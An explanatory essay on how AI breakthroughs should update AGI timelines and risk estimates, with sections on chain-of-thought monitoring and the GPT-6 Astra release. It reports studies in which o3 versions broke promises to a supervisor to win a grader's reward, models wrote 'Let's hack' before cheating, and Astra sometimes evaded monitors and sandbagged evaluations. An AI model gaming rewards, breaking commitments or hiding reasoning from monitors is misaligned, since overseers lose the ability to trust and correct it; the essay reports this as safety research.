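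Tests that isolate research judgement favour people over AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on specific approaches. This test measures how well AI anticipates researchers more than how original AI is, because a brilliant idea that nobody published would score badly.

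AI may still speed up invention by making people's ideas easier to test. If it doubled the pace of the search, the next five years would cover as much ground as ten years at the current pace, and the chance of another transformer-sized advance in that time would rise from 43% to 63%. Forecasters who believe this should shorten their timelines now instead of waiting for the advance.

### Five questions for a new method

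A forecaster can judge a new method by asking:

1. Was it expected by now, and at this size?
2. How many different kinds of task does it improve?
3. Is it a one-off jump, or has it changed the rate of progress?
4. Which obstacle did it remove, and who had named that obstacle beforehand?
5. Do the gains continue at larger scale, and can other groups reproduce them?

Reasoning training was partly expected when it arrived in late 2024, because researchers had wanted to combine language models with reinforcement learning for years. But the size of o3's gains surprised many people. A forecaster who had given such a method a 60% chance of arriving by then, and AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, could not consistently raise the AGI estimate above 33% (20% divided by 60%) just because the method had arrived. The gains were broad within mathematics, programming and science but weaker elsewhere. In OpenAI's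 own tests, people did not prefer o1 to GPT-4o for some kinds of writing.

Only three months separated o1 from o3, so nobody could yet tell whether progress had jumped once or was continuing at a faster rate. The method had made progress on adapting to unfamiliar puzzles, an obstacle Chollet had named in 2019, though o3 had trained on similar puzzles and used a great deal of computation. The evidence on scaling was better. OpenAI had shown that o1's results in competition mathematics improved steadily with more training and more thinking time, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had released early reasoning models in November. Together, these answers would have justified raising a 20% estimate to between 25% and 30%, with a further rise if the faster pace lasted through 2025.

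Continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after training without losing old ones, is a good candidate for the next such method. So many researchers are working on it that its arrival would not be very surprising. Suppose someone gives it a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035. Learning that continual learning had arrived by the end of 2030 could raise their AGI estimate to at most 29%. If they would raise it to 25%, they should lower it to about 8% if 2030 ends without continual learning. A convincing result in 2027 would justify a larger increase, because they would have thought it unlikely so soon.

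A method that let models keep learning on the job would address an obstacle that Sutton and many others have named in advance. But a demonstration could easily look better than it is. Agents already keep notes and look things up, so a company could advertise a larger memory as learning. A fair test would put a model in an unfamiliar job for a month, then compare it with a fresh copy that had only its notes. If the experienced model did no better, the obstacle would remain. If it did much better, testers would still need to check that it had kept its old skills and that the method also worked in jobs where nobody can score the results automatically.

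Continual learning could also change the rate of progress more than reasoning training did. A system that learns from its work could improve between releases, and a company might combine what thousands of its copies had learned. Confirming this improvement would take longer than running a benchmark, because researchers would need to see the same model still getting better months after its release.

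## Does a breakthrough that brings AGI closer also make it more dangerous?

A breakthrough can bring AGI closer without making it more dangerous, and it can make AGI more dangerous without changing the date. The risk of an AI catastrophe by a given year, such as people permanently losing control of AI, is the product of two probabilities:

risk by 2035 = chance of AGI by 2035 × chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by then

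The last term is the conditional risk. This table uses invented numbers to show how a new method could affect the total.

| | Chance of AGI by 2035 | Conditional risk | Total risk by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| After a method that makes AGI safer | 60% | 6% | 3.6% |
| After a method that makes AGI more dangerous | 60% | 12% | 7.2% |

With a 60% chance of AGI, total risk falls only if the conditional risk drops below about 6.7%. That requires developers to use the safer method in place of a more dangerous one. If the method only adds another route to AGI, however safe, total risk stays at 4% or higher, because the cases in which AGI was already going to arrive by 2035 account for that much by themselves.

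Some of the rise in risk by 2035 may also be risk that would otherwise have come later. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive eventually, with a 12% conditional risk if it comes by 2035 and 8% if it comes afterwards. Raising the chance of arrival by 2035 from 40% to 60% increases the risk by that date from 4.8% to 7.2%, but the risk over all years rises only from 9.6% to 10.4%. The size of this long-run increase depends on how much safer a later arrival would have been. People may become more worried simply because AGI now looks more certain, as in Carlsmith's example of predictable worry.

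### Time to prepare

The risk from AGI, if it is built, depends on how much time people have to prepare, what goals the training method tends to produce, whether people can read the system's reasoning, how suddenly its abilities appear, and how many developers can copy the method. An earlier date directly changes only the first of these. Losing a few years does the most harm to work that takes calendar time, such as passing laws or training researchers, and less to research that can't make much progress until advanced systems exist to study.

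A new method can also leave little time between building a system and relying on it. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August 2026. By that account, the company put about 10,000 copies to work on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September, four days into training. Nobody could have known by then whether the model was aligned, meaning that its goals matched what its developers intended. The danger from copies working on mathematics depends on what else they can access, but the same schedule would be much riskier for agents with access to important computer systems. If AI is speeding up AI research, developers will have even less time to check whether a model is aligned.

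### Was it good news that language models grasp human values?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) long warned about machines that follow instructions too literally. Its researcher Nate Soares gave the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron but left out everything else he cared about.

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 had made this problem look easier than MIRI expected. GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what people meant, even when they worded their requests imperfectly. Developers might therefore soon be able to use a model's judgments of whether outcomes are good as a workable description of human values. According to Barnett, MIRI had expected it to be difficult both to describe human values and to get AI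 to pursue them, and describing them now looked much less difficult. He did not argue that GPT-4 cared about those values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI not to understand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He had always thought the hard part was getting a system to act on human values, and that their complexity mattered because it made this harder. One commenter compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a stranger and asking them, since both are easy to program but neither makes a powerful AI act on the answer. Another replied that the comparison fails because a language model's understanding could be part of the system making the decisions, with access to all of that system's information.

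How much GPT-4's ethical answers should reduce the conditional risk depends on how hard people thought each part of the problem was. Suppose success requires people to describe the right goals and the AI to adopt them, and each has an independent 50% chance. The chance of success is 25%, and solving the first problem would double it. Someone who had already given the first problem a 95% chance of being solved would go only from 47.5% to 50%. Two people could therefore both reason correctly and still change their estimates by very different amounts. Many of MIRI's supporters would also deny that GPT-4 had solved the first problem, because a description that works in conversation might fail once a far more capable system pursues it to extremes.

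One critic of Yudkowsky's reply thought it was informative that language models grasped human concepts well before superintelligence, when researchers could still make use of that understanding. The critic said Yudkowsky had expected AI to do this only around the time it became superintelligent. Someone in the discussion suggested making systems think in text that people can read. MIRI's researchers accepted that they had not expected such good language ability so early, but doubted that it solved a major part of the problem.

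Yudkowsky also considered the success of deep learning a "huge update against alignment success", because neural networks are so hard to understand. He considered the possibility that language models would be central to advanced AI a small update towards alignment success, since readable sentences might then play an essential part in the AI's thinking. Someone could agree with both judgments and still conclude that deep learning had made AGI more dangerous overall.

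Barnett makes a stronger claim in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He thinks GPT-4's good behaviour is significant evidence, though not proof, that smarter systems will be alignable too. But a system could behave well in familiar situations for several reasons. Commenting on Barnett's 2023 post, Vojta Kovarik accepted that language models care about people's preferences in some sense, but asked whether this would hold for powerful systems under pressure. He said he would change his mind if models could resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around their safety training, without extra filters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that its new model was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, even without such filters. This is real progress on the test Kovarik named beforehand, although it falls short of a model that nobody can jailbreak.

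### Did reasoning training make AI safer or more dangerous?

Reasoning training made systems think in readable text, much as one commenter on Barnett's post had suggested, although companies adopted it mainly to get better results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why readable reasoning could help with safety. In a transformer, information moves only upwards through a fixed stack of layers. The model can carry a result from the top back to the bottom only by writing it down as text and then reading it. Any long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the written chain of thought, which people can usually understand because models first learn from human writing.

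The training method also puts less pressure on models to write misleading thoughts, because the chain of thought doesn't have to look harmless when developers reward only the final answer. Models planning to cheat on a task have written "Let's hack", and a second AI system can watch for such statements. This monitoring misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Korbak and colleagues expect it to work best for dangerous acts that need long planning, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer.

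They also warn that developers could lose this advantage in four ways. Much more reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary language. Developers might directly reward thoughts that look good, or do so indirectly by training the final answers to look good. New designs might let models do long reasoning without writing it down. Penalising a bad thought may teach the model to hide it and still do the bad thing, but direct rewards and penalties are especially tempting because they look like an obvious way to improve a model.

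The argument that reasoning training did harm is about the goals it gives models. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's work. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to get a high score will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used saved versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

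They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. For the other, they swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

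| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model loyal to OpenAI's leaders would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column, where the leaders wanted the task finished, but the late version did the opposite. In one example, it recalled that the leaders treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, then broke its promise because it expected the grader to reward that. This is close to what Yudkowsky feared, since the model knew what its developers wanted and did something else.

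The researchers repeated the comparison with harmless choices of programming style, using four versions of o3 and 14 sets of tasks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. When the grader was not involved, the balance between the other three changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents. An open model also became much more sensitive to the grader after others trained it to cheat on coding tests. On one set of tasks, switching the grader's preference changed its behaviour by 86 percentage points, up from 33 before the training.

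Two simple models suggest why this happens. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology to show that a trait can spread during training because it tends to occur alongside high-scoring behaviour, even if nothing rewards the trait. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely, because trying to please the grader works on all of them. If real training behaves this way, the broad training that would help reach AGI could also make it more dangerous. Neither model shows how strong the effect would be in a real system.

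The o3 results are good evidence that this kind of training can produce reward-seeking, but weaker evidence that reasoning training raised the overall risk. They come from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and released models also get safety training. Højmark and colleagues did not compare reasoning training with the older method of rewarding answers that people like, which could teach a model to please its raters.

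The researchers noticed the problem partly because o3 often wrote about its grader in its readable reasoning. But Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for one Claude model contained internal signs that the model was aware of the grader, even though neither the instructions nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. Reasoning training therefore seems to have created both a danger and a partial way to detect it. Whether that tradeoff was worthwhile depends largely on how long the reasoning stays readable.

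### Astra and the loss of readable reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. It was also less likely to write incriminating thoughts. When instructed to try, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors, and it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. These changes have opposite effects on the conditional risk, and they are hard to weigh separately because a model that is harder to monitor might get fewer flags without behaving any better.

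A new method may have contributed. Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article about experts' concerns over Astra, describes a design called a looped transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers several times before writing anything, so the model can do more reasoning internally. Studies have found that this design can match an ordinary transformer with 50% to 90% less computation. A method like this could bring AGI closer by making AI cheaper, but it could also make AGI more dangerous because its reasoning would be hidden.

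It is unclear how much of the decline in monitorability the looped design explains. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning readable, and Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes much of the decline to greater ability but considers the decline too large for ability alone to explain. If greater ability explained all of it, avoiding looped designs would not preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, and other companies would soon have the same problem. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already reported that their newest models are harder to monitor, although Google says its model's reasoning is still readable.

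The change was also sudden. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the model's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass seven minutes by about 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because their tests were nearly too easy for Astra, but even its lower limit of eight minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028. A sudden gain like this is dangerous because developers may be relying on safeguards that assume the old limit. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt called it "extremely concerning" that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics without writing down its reasoning, according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

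Several experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo made the same point in reply to Pachocki and asked him to help create an industry standard. Cheap methods are especially likely to spread, and rivals released their own reasoning models within months of o1. If each developer using a method has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of five developers causes one is 9.6%. The inventor's own caution cannot prevent this increase. Hidden reasoning could slow one form of copying, however, because rivals often train their models on the written reasoning of better ones.

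### When should a shorter timeline change plans?

A shorter timeline is a reason to change plans only if it makes a different plan best. Suppose an organisation working on AI risk has three options. The values in this table are again invented.

| Plan | Value if AGI arrives by 2035 | Value if it arrives later | Average value at a 40% chance of early AGI | Average value at a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
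| Designed for early AGI | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Designed for late AGI | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Useful in both cases | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The flexible plan is best whenever the chance of early AGI is between 30% and 62.5%. If a breakthrough raises this chance from 40% to 60%, the organisation should keep the same plan, even though the update is large. If the chance then rose to 65%, the organisation should switch plans. Staying flexible means giving up some value, though. If the flexible plan were worth only 5 in each case, one of the specialised plans would always be better.

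Different decisions also depend on different parts of a timeline. Someone considering a five-year project, such as founding a research field, mainly needs to know the chance that AGI will arrive before the project produces results. If that chance is 20%, the project keeps about 80% of its value. If a breakthrough raises the chance to 35%, the project loses about a fifth of what remains, which may not change the decision if the project was twice as good as the alternatives. If news made Lifland 90% confident of the automated coder by 2050 instead of 2070, it would barely affect this choice, but a small rise in his probability for the next three years could.

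One reason to give early dates more weight than their probability alone suggests is that people will be less prepared if AGI comes soon. Another is that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. But some of the most valuable work takes years to produce results, and a plan that depends on today's leading companies or governments may be useless by 2040. A group of organisations can prepare for both early and late dates by dividing the work between them. Waiting for forecasters to agree is a poor alternative, since they may still disagree when it is too late to start work that takes years.

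News about how dangerous AGI would be can justify a new plan even when the expected arrival date hasn't changed. If models stop writing down their reasoning, safety researchers should put more effort into other ways of checking them, whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2045. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its tests of Astra.

Tracking how readable models' reasoning remains is useful across the same range of dates and takes few resources. Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly report five things: whether qualified outsiders can see a model's reasoning and the relevant details of its design, how readable the reasoning is, how well it matches what the model actually computes, how much harmful behaviour monitors miss, and how much monitors benefit from reading the reasoning. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published only some of these items,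 or none, by mid-October 2026, though each item had been reported by at least one company.
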